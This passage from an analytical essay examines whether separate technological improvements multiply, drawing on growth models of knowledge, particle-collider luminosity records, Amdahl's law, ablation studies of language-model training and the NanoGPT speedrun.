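All these comparisons assume a particular measure of knowledge, W. If we use the logarithm of W instead, Kurzweil's linear link with feedback becomes Moravec's baseline, even though computers do all of the research in Kurzweil's description and none of it in Moravec's. The claims that performance is linear in knowledge and that knowledge grows in proportion to performance therefore have no definite meaning until we choose a measure of knowledge.

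The shape of the curve can depend on which findings count as knowledge. Sandberg cites Rescher's law, under which the number of first-rate scientific findings grows with the logarithm of total investment, while the number of second-rate findings may grow in proportion to it. If a technology's performance also rose in proportion to investment, it would grow linearly with the number of second-rate findings but exponentially with the number of first-rate ones.

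The shape of "knowledge growth" depends on what one counts. The number of publications has grown by between 5% and 9% a year, but Milojević (2015), in *Quantifying the Cognitive Extent of Science*, argues that this growth doesn't reflect how far science has expanded its range of ideas. She counted the distinct phrases in the titles of 20 million papers in physics, astronomy and biomedicine, using batches of 10,000 phrases so that volume wouldn't affect the result. The periods in which the range of concepts grew did not necessarily match those in which publication grew. *Freshness and Informativity Weighted Cognitive Extent* (2024) reports a similar gap in computational linguistics, where the number of papers rose exponentially and the number of distinct concepts per batch rose more slowly. Neither study's count measures W, because a batch of titles shows how varied research is, not how much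 people know in total, and a concept in a title may do nothing for performance.

One way to avoid the problem is to eliminate W and ask how the growth of performance depends on performance itself. Both exponential rows of the table then reduce to dV/dt = V. The multiplicative link with feedback gives dV/dt = V², and the square-root link makes dV/dt constant. These equations involve only V and time, which people can measure. But dV/dt = V only means that performance grows exponentially, which is what the argument was meant to explain. Knowledge adds to the explanation only if someone can measure it independently of performance.

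Singularities depend less on the choice of measure than exponentials do. Ord notes that if a quantity becomes infinite at some date, its logarithm does too, whereas the logarithm of an exponential is a straight line. But some singularities come only from the measure. His example is a system's average time between failures, which becomes infinite when the system reaches 100% reliability, even though nothing remarkable happens on that date when reliability is measured as a percentage.

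### Resources inside the feedback loop

Kurzweil's first double exponential also has a hidden assumption, that the resources N grow on a fixed schedule whatever happens to knowledge. Sandberg objected that knowledge should affect N too. Moravec had already tried something similar in 1999. He supposed that the power of each computer and the number of computers both grow in proportion to knowledge, so total computing power grows as W². This is the reasoning behind the squared link in the table. With a steady human contribution added, his solution was W = tan(t), which becomes infinite at t = π/2.

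A weaker response of resources also produces a singularity. If the link stays linear but N rises only as performance to the power 0.1, doubling performance raises spending by about 7%. The exponent in the growth equation is then 1.1, and the singularity comes at t = 10. An opposing effect of the same size, such as discoveries becoming harder to find, would bring the exponent back to 1.

Whether growth explodes therefore depends on the combined effect of the feedback loops. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2001) shows that knowledge can become infinite even if its own exponent is below 1, provided that research also draws on capital that grows along with knowledge. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines two feedback loops in one model. Research in one sector makes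 research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth in this model becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. Kurzweil's fixed schedule for N leaves out the second loop, and his constant c₂ leaves out the diminishing returns. These omissions have opposite effects on his curve, so one can't tell without measurements whether it is too high or too low.

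Sandberg defends such models, even though their results change so easily, because they "force us to show our assumptions". He thinks their predictions may matter less than seeing how the outcome changes with the assumptions. He also warns that people who already believe in a singularity are more likely to fit models that contain one.

Measuring the links would narrow the range of possible curves, though perhaps not by much. Ord points out that whether a process has a singularity depends on its returns at every level, including levels that nobody has reached. An exponent above 1 over some measured range is evidence for a singularity, but returns could still fall beyond that range. If the measured exponent is close to 1, ordinary measurement error is enough to leave it unclear whether the true value is above or below 1.

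## When separate improvements multiply and when they do not

Knowledge has no agreed unit, but engineers can still find out how two particular improvements combine by measuring how much each changes performance on its own and how much the two change it together. How they combine depends mostly on how the parts of the technology contribute to its performance.

### Performance as a product

The assumption that improvements multiply is easiest to justify when performance is a product of separate factors and each innovation changes only one of them. Particle colliders are a well-documented example. Physicists judge a collider mainly by its luminosity, which determines how many reactions of a given kind it produces per second. *On Phenomenology of Complex Scientific Systems* (Shiltsev, 2011) describes luminosity as a product of several factors, such as how often the beams meet, how many particles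 each beam contains and how tightly the beams overlap. Adding 10% more protons raises luminosity by 10%, whatever the values of the other factors.

Between 2001 and 2011, the peak luminosity of the Tevatron, a proton-antiproton collider at the American laboratory Fermilab, rose about 50-fold. Shiltsev, who worked at Fermilab, attributes the rise to some 30 improvements, each worth between a few percent and 40%. The average was 14% per step, and 1.14 to the power 30 is about 51. He also finds exponential growth in many other fields, from lasers and fusion experiments to galaxy surveys. His explanation is that engineers aim for a percentage gain on what they already have, and achieve such gains step after step.

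*Overview of the Tevatron Collider Complex* (Holmes, Moore and Shiltsev, 2011) lists 32 improvements with their dates and gains. Multiplying the gains gives a factor of about 51, close to the 54-fold rise that the paper reports, whereas adding them would give only 5.3.

This is weaker evidence than it looks that the innovations were independent. Each gain is the ratio of luminosity after a change to luminosity just before it, and successive ratios always multiply to the overall ratio, however the improvements interact. In 2005, for example, Fermilab began using an electron beam to cool the antiprotons, which raised luminosity by about 25%. If this improvement was independent of the earlier ones, it would also have added 25% in 2001, but we can't tell from the list whether it would have.

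Gordon Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, used a similar breakdown to forecast a slowdown. The number of components on the most complex chips had doubled every year since 1959, which made a factor of about 65,000. Larger chips accounted for a factor of 20 and finer lines for a factor of 32. That left a factor of about 100, which Moore credited to "cleverness" in the design of devices and circuits. (Since he calculated cleverness as the remainder, the three factors were bound to multiply to the total.)

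Cleverness had contributed the most, but Moore thought it could add at most another factor of four. The other two trends alone would double the number of components about every 1.7 years, and Moore forecast a doubling about every two years by the end of the decade. When one of the factors being multiplied stops improving, growth slows but can remain exponential.

### When changing one factor changes another

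Even when performance is the product of several factors, improvements to them may not multiply, because changing one factor can change the others. The designers of the Japanese collider SuperKEKB planned to double the beam currents of its predecessor, KEKB, and to cut the beta function at the collision point to a twentieth (Akai, Furukawa and Koiso, 2018, *SuperKEKB Collider*). The beta function describes how tightly magnets focus the beams, and a smaller value is better. The designers expected a third factor, the beam-beam parameter, which reflects how strongly the beams disturb each other, to stay almost the same, so the two improvements would multiply to a 40-fold gain in luminosity.

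SuperKEKB holds the world record for luminosity, but by June 2026 its peak was only about 2.5 times KEKB's, according to figures in Haigh, Horak and colleagues (2026), *Anomaly Detection in Bunch Oscillations for Early Warning of Sudden Beam Loss*. It falls short partly because the operators have not reached the planned settings. In December 2024, the currents were close to KEKB's and the beta function was about a sixth of KEKB's (Zimmermann 2025, *FCC-ee Lessons from SuperKEKB*). Those settings should have raised luminosity roughly sixfold, but it rose only 2.4-fold because the beam-beam parameter had fallen by more than half in both beams.

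Zimmermann also reports a more direct measurement, made when operators tightened the focus from 1 mm to 0.8 mm. Luminosity relative to the beam currents should have risen by 25%. It rose by about 20% when the bunches of particles carried little current, but by only about 12% at somewhat higher currents, which were still far below the design values. The 40-fold forecast came from multiplying the gain from current by the gain from focus, but the gain from focus shrinks as the current rises.

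The collider's flaws interact as well. Zimmermann lists seven, including errors in the magnet coils and noise from the system that steadies the beam, and estimates that each would cut luminosity by 20% to 50%. If these losses multiplied, about 2% of the design value would remain. He tentatively puts the true figure at about 30%, and writes that the factors "are not truly multiplicative", because once one flaw has enlarged the beam, the others reduce luminosity less.

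When losses overlap, engineers who tested repairs one at a time would also underestimate what the repairs could do together. Suppose two flaws each halve luminosity on their own, but together leave 30% of it instead of 25%. Repairing either flaw raises luminosity from 30% to 50%, which multiplies it by 1.67. Repairing both raises it to 100%, which multiplies it by 3.33, more than 1.67 × 1.67 = 2.78.

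### Overlap, replacement and dependence

Innovations can fail to multiply in several ways, including the obsolescence and dilution that Moravec conceded in 1999.

Two innovations may remove the same waste. Fields, Bodik and colleagues, in *Interaction Cost and Shotgun Profiling*, describe an example from inside a computer processor. A program waits 100 cycles for one piece of data and then 100 more for a second, while the processor does 100 cycles of arithmetic, so the run takes 200 cycles. Eliminating either wait cuts the run to 100 cycles, which doubles the speed. Eliminating both still leaves 100 cycles of arithmetic, so the two improvements together also only double the speed.

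One innovation may also replace another. Fermilab originally planned to recover and reuse the antiprotons left at the end of each run. According to Holmes et al., the plan ran into technical difficulties, and electron cooling worked so well that there was little reason to persist. Knowing how to recycle antiprotons might have been quite useful on a Tevatron without electron cooling, but it added nothing to the actual machine. It would still count as knowledge in Kurzweil's W.

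Other innovations work only alongside something else. If the two waits in the processor happen at the same time, eliminating one saves nothing because the program still has to wait for the other. In a less extreme case, new electronics at the Tevatron let operators locate the beam to within about 10 micrometres instead of 100. Holmes and colleagues don't give a luminosity gain for this upgrade. It let operators see and correct small shifts in the beam's orbit, so much of its value appears in the gains from other improvements. This makes it hard to count innovations as equal units of knowledge that each multiply performance by the same factor.

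### The joint-gain test

To test whether two improvements, A and B, multiply, engineers need to measure performance with neither, with each alone, and with both. If A alone raises performance by a factor of a, and B alone by a factor of b, then both together should raise it by a factor of ab if the improvements multiply. A smaller joint gain means they overlap, and a larger one means they reinforce each other.

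| Improvements | A alone | B alone | Product | Both | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% more clock ticks per second, 20% more calculations per tick | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.44 | 1.44 | multiply |
| Eliminating two successive waits beside 100 cycles of arithmetic | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | overlap |
| Repairing the two collider flaws above | 1.67 | 1.67 | 2.78 | 3.33 | reinforce |
| Eliminating two simultaneous waits before 100 cycles of arithmetic | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | reinforce |

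Fields and colleagues use an additive version of this test. They subtract the time that each improvement saves alone from the time saved by making both, and call the improvements independent if the result is zero. Kurzweil instead needs the factors to multiply, and two improvements can meet one standard while failing the other.

The test quickly becomes impractical as the number of improvements grows, because covering every combination of n improvements takes 2ⁿ measurements. For the Tevatron's 32 improvements, that is more than four billion. Testing only the 496 pairs would miss interactions among three or more improvements. Nobody is likely to remove improvements from a collider just to run this test, but removing a single change and measuring again is much easier in software, including in AI training.

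### Amdahl's law

Many tasks consist of stages that follow one another, so the total time is the sum of the times for each stage. Speed-ups of different stages then don't multiply, even if the stages are independent.

The best-known analysis comes from computing. In *Validity of the single processor approach to achieving large scale computing capabilities* (1967), Gene Amdahl argued against relying on many processors working in parallel. About 40% of the instructions in real programs managed data, and these apparently had to run in sequence. He thought programmers might cut that share by half but were unlikely to cut it by two-thirds. A program could therefore run at most five to seven times faster, however fast the rest of it became.

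Amdahl's law is the general formula. If a fraction s of the running time can't be shortened and the rest becomes N times faster, then

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

As N grows, this approaches 1/s but never reaches it.

The table shows what happens to a 100-second task with two equal halves, A and B, when engineers speed up one or both.

| Speed-up of A | Speed-up of B | Total time (seconds) | Overall speed-up |
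|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 100 | 1 |
| 10 times | none | 55 | 1.82 |
| 100 times | none | 50.5 | 1.98 |
| 10 times | 10 times | 10 | 10 |

A tenfold speed-up of A makes the whole task only 1.82 times as fast, because B still takes 50 seconds. A second tenfold speed-up of A adds only about 9%. Even if A took no time, the whole task would be only twice as fast as it was originally.

If engineers speed up both halves tenfold, however, the whole task becomes ten times as fast, far more than the 3.3 times that multiplying 1.82 by 1.82 would give. By the additive standard of Fields and colleagues, the two improvements are independent, since each saves 45 seconds and together they save 90. They still fail the multiplicative test, because speeding up B makes the task 1.82 times as fast if A is slow and 5.5 times as fast if A is already fast.

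An unimproved part does more harm in a sum than in a product. If the designers of Moore's chips had stopped finding clever layouts, larger chips and finer lines would still have multiplied the number of components, and the layout would not have limited that growth. In Amdahl's case, which is a sum, the part that doesn't improve eventually stops almost all progress. Amdahl concluded that effort spent on parallel processing is wasted unless sequential processing improves by nearly as much.

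### Gains that multiply but shrink

Improvements that multiply perfectly can still produce little growth if each is smaller than the last, as in the earlier example of gains that halve each time. The next table compares that case with a constant gain of 20% and with gains that shrink more slowly.

| Gain from the k-th innovation | After 10 | After 50 | After 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every time | 6.2 | about 9,100 | about 4 × 10³⁹ |
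| 20%/k (20%, 10%, 6.7%, 5%...) | 1.75 | 2.4 | 3.8 |
| half the previous gain (20%, 10%, 5%, 2.5%...) | 1.46 | 1.46 | 1.46 |

Every pair of innovations in this table would pass the joint-gain test, but long-run growth depends on whether the gains add up to a finite total. The halving gains sum to 40%. Since 1 + x is never more than e^x, performance can't exceed e^0.4, or about 1.49, times its starting level.

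With gains of 20%/k, the sum has no limit, so performance can grow without limit too, but extremely slowly. It rises roughly as the fifth root of the number of innovations, so each doubling takes 32 times as many innovations as the one before. To keep performance growing exponentially, a field with such gains would have to produce innovations 32 times as fast each time performance doubled.

The Tevatron's gains shrank much less than this. The first sixteen improvements on Fermilab's list averaged about 16% and the last sixteen about 10%. If the gains had started at 25% and shrunk in proportion to 1/k, the last would have been less than 1%, but it was about 8%. The list covers only major improvements, though, so it may leave out many small ones.

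Progress nevertheless slowed a great deal, partly because improvements arrived less often. The first sixteen took about three and a half years and the last sixteen about six. Shiltsev's figures imply that luminosity doubled about every six months until mid-2002, every 17 months from then until 2007, and every six years after that. He says luminosity growth usually fades once a collider's operators have fully explored the possible improvements.

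Growth tends to be fastest at the very start, when a machine runs far below its potential. In 2010 the luminosity of the Large Hadron Collider, which succeeded the Tevatron as the most powerful collider, doubled every two weeks on average. At that pace it would have reached its design value in mid-2011, but Shiltsev (2012), in *Performance evolution and expectations management*, warned that nobody familiar with colliders expected this. The Tevatron's luminosity also rose quickly at first, growing 12,000-fold in three months early in 1987. After such a start, progress depends on finding and solving many separate problems.

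### Bottlenecks and new designs

A defender of the multiplicative link can reply that engineers turn to whichever part is holding the technology back instead of improving the same part repeatedly. In the two-halves example, suppose they alternate, speeding up A tenfold, then B, then A again. The successive innovations make the whole task 1.82 times as fast, then 5.5 times, then 1.82 times again, so every two innovations together make it ten times as fast. Over the long run, performance then grows exponentially with the number of innovations, although each one multiplies it by about 3.2 on average instead of 10.

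This reply works as long as the bottleneck is about as easy to improve as anything else. Amdahl granted that engineers had so far overcome one obstacle after another, but he also said of bottlenecks, "If it were easy they would not have been left as bottlenecks." Engineers tend to make the easy improvements first, so the parts that limit a mature technology are likely to be hard to improve.

Users can sometimes avoid a bottleneck by changing the task. In *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, John Gustafson (1988) pointed out that people with a more powerful computer usually run a larger problem on it, such as a simulation with a finer grid. Roughly speaking, only the parallel part of the work grows. He reported speed-ups of 1,016 to 1,021 on 1,024 processors in three applications at Sandia National Laboratories. With their sequential shares of 0.4% to 0.8%, Amdahl's formula would allow a speed-up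 of only about 110 to 200.

Gustafson measures speedup against the time a single processor would have needed for the larger problem. This measure makes sense for someone who wants as much calculation as possible, and it suits Kurzweil's V, which counts calculations. It is less helpful to someone who needs the original task finished sooner, because Amdahl's limit still applies to that task.

New designs can also introduce new factors to improve. Shiltsev estimates that the energy of particle accelerators doubled roughly every three to four years for decades. The usual explanation is that physicists kept changing the technique, and built each new type of machine to reach two to seven times its predecessor's energy. The trend could therefore continue after improvements to any one technique had run out.

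Such a chain continues only if each new design delivers most of what its designers expect, and SuperKEKB shows how a design can create its own bottleneck. Its engineers developed a new type of flange to join sections of the beam pipe with less electrical disturbance to the beam. Some of the flanges leaked, so workers applied a vacuum sealant. Zimmermann reports that flakes of degraded sealant are suspected of causing sudden beam losses, which damage equipment and make it harder to raise the current. The losses have become less frequent since workers removed the sealant from the positron ring's flanges, but Haigh and colleagues still count 102 of them in 155 days of operation in 2025 and 2026.

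## Whether improvements in AI training multiply

AI researchers, unlike collider engineers, can remove one innovation from a training program, train the model again and see how much worse it gets. They call this an ablation. Most ablations concern pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict the next word or word fragment in a large body of text. Researchers usually judge the model by its loss, which measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen.

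### Compute-equivalent gain

A given drop in loss can take little computation early in training and a great deal later, so researchers often convert the drop into computation. The compute-equivalent gain of an innovation is the factor by which training computation would have to rise to match its effect. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) take a model trained with the innovation using computation C, and estimate the computation C′ that a model without it would need to perform as well. The gain is C′/C.

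Amodei's compute multipliers are gains of this kind. Since each gain is a ratio, forecasters usually assume that the gains multiply one another, and then multiply the combined gain by the amount of computation used. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines "effective compute" as this product, so a developer with three times the efficiency and five times the computation has 15 times the effective compute.

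The best-known estimate of the total gain comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024). They fitted a statistical model to the results of several hundred published language models, rather than testing innovations separately. They estimated that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists this alongside two other estimates, with halving times of 6 and 7.5 months.

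### Taking a model apart

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They built a small Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, with 3.6 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). They put back older components one at a time and measured how much more computation the model needed to reach the same loss.

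The modern way of encoding word positions gave an efficiency gain of 1.44, and the modern activation function (a step inside each layer) gave 1.17. Normalising the signal before each layer instead of after it gave 1.87. Together with two smaller gains, these multiply to 3.55. But when the researchers put back all the old components at once, efficiency fell by a factor of only 1.33.

They also compared the modern model with an LSTM, the main design before the Transformer. The gain was 7.9, but multiplying the separate gains predicted 21.7. This comparison adds little independent evidence, because the prediction includes the same 3.55 and is too high by about the same factor.

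Gundlach and colleagues call the gains "sub-multiplicative". Their explanation is roughly that modern components are suited to each other, not that the innovations get in each other's way. A Model T engine would probably run worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, because the other parts no longer suit it. Similarly, removing one modern component at a time makes each look more valuable than it was when engineers first added it.

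Two innovations might double efficiency together but do nothing separately, like eliminating the processor's two simultaneous waits. By the joint-gain test, which starts from the old model, they reinforce each other. But removing either one loses the whole doubling, so ablations show a factor of 2 for each. Multiplying those factors gives a joint gain of 4, twice the true figure. In the Transformer experiment, too, at least one component must improve efficiency more when others are present. So the innovations aren't independent in Kurzweil's sense, and a forecaster who multiplies ablation results will overestimate the total.

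The size of the error is much less certain. The 1.33 comes from curves that Gundlach and colleagues fitted across many model sizes. When they compared individual training runs, the joint gain was 2.7, much closer to 3.55. That may be the fairer comparison, since the separate gains also came from individual runs.

### Combining data, models and later training

In September 2026, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* reported a larger joint test. The researchers trained models on every combination of seven public model recipes and seven public collections of training text from 2019 to 2025. With 10¹⁹ calculations per model, the gain from the oldest to the newest was 12.0 for data and 3.7 for recipes.

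If these gains multiplied, the newest recipe with the newest data would be about 44 times as efficient as the oldest recipe with the oldest data. The measured joint gain was about 15 times over six years, or 1.57 times a year. Yet the researchers describe the gains as "mostly independent", because the sum of a data effect and a recipe effect explains 88% of the variation in benchmark scores.

Both findings can be true. The 88% describes the whole grid in benchmark points, and the other 12% can easily include a shortfall when the newest recipe is combined with the newest data. But forecasters multiply gains measured in computation, and on that measure the joint gain is only a third of the product of the separate gains.

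Whether two innovations interfere can also depend on how strongly researchers apply them. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) tested ways of altering scarce training text so that a model can learn more from repeated passes over it. Adding random noise to 15% of the text interfered with training the model to predict words further ahead, because the noise corrupted the context needed for those predictions. With 5% noise, combining these two techniques with right-to-left prediction reached a loss of 3.805, compared with 3.841 for the best single technique. This shows that the three techniques are compatible, but not that their gains fully multiply.

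Post-training, the further training and other enhancements that follow pretraining, is harder to test. According to Epoch AI's summary of the 2023 paper by Davidson, Denain and colleagues, most individual gains are between 5 and 30 times. Multiplying two such gains would give between 25 and 900 times, so whether they overlap matters a great deal. Davidson, Denain and colleagues warn that these gains may interact with scale.

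Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and a program rewards its successes, is probably an example. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that the technique only works if the model succeeds at least occasionally. It could therefore be nearly worthless in a small model and very valuable in a large one. Forethought thinks this is likely but knows of no work that cleanly measures how the gain varies with the amount of computation.

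### Speed-ups under fair tuning

An optimizer is the rule that adjusts a model's parameters during training. AdamW has long been the standard, and many papers have claimed that a new optimizer trains models 1.4 to 2 times as fast. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared ten alternatives with AdamW on models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters, tuning the settings of each optimizer separately. No alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW, and the speedup from the best ones fell to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters.

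Many of the larger claims came from comparisons with a badly tuned AdamW. In one widely copied recipe for a model of 100 million parameters, tuning only the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) made AdamW up to twice as fast. Multiplying a twofold gain from tuning by a claimed twofold gain from a new optimizer gives a fourfold gain, but the actual combined gain would be at most about 2.8-fold.

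Other researchers dispute that the advantage shrinks with size. In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that three of the new optimizers stayed about 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They adjusted the learning rate and weight decay (a setting that keeps parameters small) in a particular way as models grew. When they used another rule that works well for AdamW, the optimizer Muon fell to less than 1.1 times AdamW's efficiency at the largest size.

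Such disagreements are hard to settle because, as Qiu and colleagues note, a 2% difference in loss can mean a 40% difference in estimated computation. Slightly mistuning a model can therefore make a typical optimizer's entire gain appear or disappear.

Wen, Dang and colleagues, who ran the first study, have since looked for a remedy. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) replaces weight decay with a method that holds constant the overall size of each parameter matrix and of each update to it. In a separate post, they report that this speeds up training by 20% to 30% compared with weight decay. If they and Qiu's group are right, better optimizers need not lose their advantage as models grow. But the optimizer's gain would then depend on a second innovation, the rule for adjusting settings, so it still wouldn't be a fixed factor.

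### When the gain depends on scale

A gain can also grow with scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers of various sizes and subtracted 1.9 from each loss, their estimate of the part that no model can eliminate. The remaining loss fell with computation C roughly as follows:

LSTM: 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

Transformer: 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

Setting the two equal shows that the computation an LSTM needs to match a Transformer grows as the Transformer's computation to the power 0.093/0.067, or about 1.39. The compute-equivalent gain is the ratio of the two amounts of computation, so it grows as the Transformer's computation to the power 0.39. Every tenfold increase in the Transformer's computation therefore more than doubles the gain.

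The Transformer's gain thus varies with scale. It was 7.9-fold at the loss the researchers used for their ablations and 29-fold at a lower loss. They extrapolate a gain of about 77-fold at the scale of leading models in 2017. By contrast, the newer components they tested in their ablations had almost the same effect at every size.

Gundlach and colleagues found one other gain that depends on scale. Around 2022, developers adopted a new rule, called Chinchilla scaling, for dividing computation between a larger model and more training text. The old and new rules work almost equally well at moderate scales, but the new one works better at large scales. The table shows how they account for the total gain at the scale of 2023.

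| Source of the gain | Estimated factor | Depends on scale? |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 | yes |
| Chinchilla scaling | 3.7 | yes |
| All other innovations they included | 2.6 | no, by assumption |
| Total | about 3,360 | |

The first two account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than Ho and colleagues' figure of 22,000. Better data might explain part of the difference, as might innovations that the study left out.

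These are long extrapolations. The largest Transformer had 29 million parameters, and the 2023 figures are for roughly 100,000 times as much computation as the experiments used. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total could range from 485 to 35,860, even if the curves still matched the measured loss at 10¹⁶ calculations. The LSTM might also scale better with more tuning, as AdamW did in the optimizer comparisons.

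The third row of the table is doubtful too. Most of it comes from mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word. Gundlach and colleagues give these a constant gain of 2, but Forethought cites two studies that found gains of 7 and 20, both increasing with scale. Those larger gains would strengthen the case that scale matters, but they would also mean the 88% is too low.

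### Extrapolating a yearly rate

If an innovation's gain grows with computation, measured efficiency can rise every year without any new innovation. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of modern mixture-of-experts models that differ only in size, with computation growing about fourfold a year. Whether progress looks exponential or absent depends only on which older architecture the models are compared with. Their efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year. Their advantage over ordinary Transformers doesn't grow, because the researchers assume a constant twofold gain.

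So a forecaster who measured the yearly efficiency gain while computation was growing quickly, and assumed it would continue when computation slowed down, would overestimate effective compute. In this example, the 63% gain would fall to about 30% if computation only doubled each year, and to zero if it stopped growing.

The estimates for real models also differ by scale. At the scale of leading models, Gundlach and colleagues' total equals a gain of about 2.1 times a year between 2012 and 2023. In *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, Gundlach gives about 1.58 times a year for models that use only 10¹⁸ calculations. For models that use 10¹⁶ calculations, the gain over the whole period could be as little as 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain expected from Moore's law in ten years.

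The distinction matters for proposals to limit the size of training runs. If efficiency tripled every year at any scale, developers could soon train dangerous models under a fixed limit. Forethought argues that such a limit would be more effective than earlier estimates imply, because much of the measured progress required larger runs.

Progress at a fixed scale may not continue at the lower rate. Forethought also suggests that each new scale may make different innovations useful, in which case past rates are less useful for predicting whether future progress will be faster or slower. The estimates are very uncertain even without these complications. Those Epoch AI collected for pretraining range from about 1.1 to 300 times a year.

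### Seventy-seven records on one task

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contestants must reach a loss of 3.28 on a fixed collection of text, using eight Nvidia H100 chips. Each record builds on the code of the one before, so the contest shows what happens when people combine many improvements on a single task.

METR (2026) counted 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, as the record time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up. The next table combines METR's count with the early times from *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) and the January 2025 time of about three minutes from *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*.

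| Records | Training time (minutes) | Speed-up | Average gain per record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 45 to 7.8 | 5.8 times | 21% |
| 10 to 20 | 7.8 to about 3 | 2.6 times | 10% |
| 20 to 77 | about 3 to 1.43 | 2.1 times | 1.3% |

The gains multiply to the total regardless of how the innovations interacted, as with the successive improvements to the Tevatron. Some of the innovations clearly did interact. Record 3 introduced Muon, which trained the model in fewer steps but added work to each step. Record 6 cut the time by another 14% by spreading that extra work across the chips, a change that would have saved no time without Muon.

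The average gain has shrunk greatly. *Aster* (2026) reports that an AI system of the same name cut the record from 96.8 seconds to 95.2, and that two earlier AI systems had gained 0.9% and 1.3%. Part of the decline comes from contestants using up known techniques. METR attributes a 6.7-fold speedup to ideas that contestants imported unchanged from existing papers and software, a 3.0-fold speedup to ideas they adapted, and only a 1.6-fold speedup to ideas they invented. Amdahl's law also applies, because steps that take a fixed time, such as loading data, take up a larger share of the total as runs get shorter.

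The number of records also doesn't measure the effort behind them. METR warns that nobody knows how many ideas contestants tried without success. Gundlach reports that Keller Jordan, who founded the contest, has said that some of the tricks probably won't help larger models. Still, the improvements together gave similar gains in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, about twelve times as many as the contest model has.

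### Steady growth without independent innovations

A defender of exponential progress can reply that developers never needed the innovations to be independent, because they test each new idea on the best system they have and keep it if the whole system improves. They don't multiply gains from separate experiments, so an idea that would have been worth 20% in an older model but is worth 5% now counts as 5%.

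This reply is right about the arithmetic. In the Dwarkesh Podcast experiment, separate gains of 1.24 and 1.51 times a year would multiply to 1.87, but the joint gain was 1.57. If the overlap stays the same from year to year, efficiency still grows exponentially, but more slowly. An increasing overlap would slow growth further unless discoveries came faster.

The speedrun offers some support for both sides. Contestants set records more often after January 2025, about four a month instead of two and a half, but this was far from enough to make up for the smaller gains. The training time had been halving about every two months, and afterwards it took about 13 months to halve. However, in the first period contestants were mostly catching up with existing research. The later pace, about 1.9 times a year, is somewhat faster than the 1.6 times a year that Gundlach estimates for models of this kind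 between 2019 and 2026. So the individual gains became much smaller while the overall rate settled close to its long-run level, though 14 months is too short to show that it will stay there.

Gains that depend on scale can also produce a steady overall rate of improvement. If computation grows by a constant percentage each year and the Transformer's advantage grows as a power of computation, measured efficiency also rises exponentially. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that most of the gain up to 2023 came from two innovations whose advantages grew with scale. A long series of small improvements that multiplied would have produced much the same curve, so a smooth curve is little evidence that developers found such a series.

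## How interacting parts slow a technology's improvement

In most machines, changing one part affects others. A more powerful motor may need a stronger frame and a larger battery, which can make the whole machine more expensive. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) presents a simple model of how such connections affect the pace of progress.

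### Redesigning linked parts by trial and error

The technology in the model has n components, which can be physical parts or steps in a production process. One step might be moving a box across a room, with a forklift that is later replaced by a conveyor belt. Each component has a cost, and the cost of the technology is their sum. A change to any component affects d components, including the one changed.

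Each attempt at innovation has three steps:

1. Pick a component at random.
2. Draw a new random cost for it and for each of the d − 1 components that depend on it.
3. Keep the new costs if their sum is lower than before. Otherwise keep the old design.

Suppose first that d = 1, so no component affects any other, and that new costs are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If a component now costs 0.1, a random redesign has a 10% chance of being cheaper. When it is cheaper, its cost is on average half the old one. Successes therefore bring the same proportional gain on average, however cheap the component already is. But they also become rarer, because halving the cost halves the chance that the next redesign will beat it. For a single component, the average cost after t attempts is

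c(t) = 1/(1 + t)

Performance per unit of cost is roughly 1/c, so it grows only linearly with the number of attempts. Kurzweil's linear link between knowledge and performance is therefore about right here if knowledge means the number of attempts, and Moravec's exponential link is about right if it means the number of successful ones.

Connections between components make success much rarer. Suppose three linked components cost 0.1 each. The three new costs must now add up to less than 0.3, and the chance of that is only 0.45%. If all three costs halve, the chance falls eightfold, whereas it only halves for a component on its own. After many attempts, cost follows a power law:

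cost ∝ t^(−1/(γd))

The higher γ (gamma) is, the harder it is to find a cheaper version of a single component. In the example above, γ equals 1.

| γd | Cost after attempts double | Attempts needed to halve the cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2 times as many |
| 2 | 71% | 4 times as many |
| 3 | 79% | 8 times as many |
| 6 | 89% | 64 times as many |

The number of components doesn't affect the exponent. A technology with more components takes longer to settle into the power law, but then improves as fast as one with fewer components and the same d and γ.

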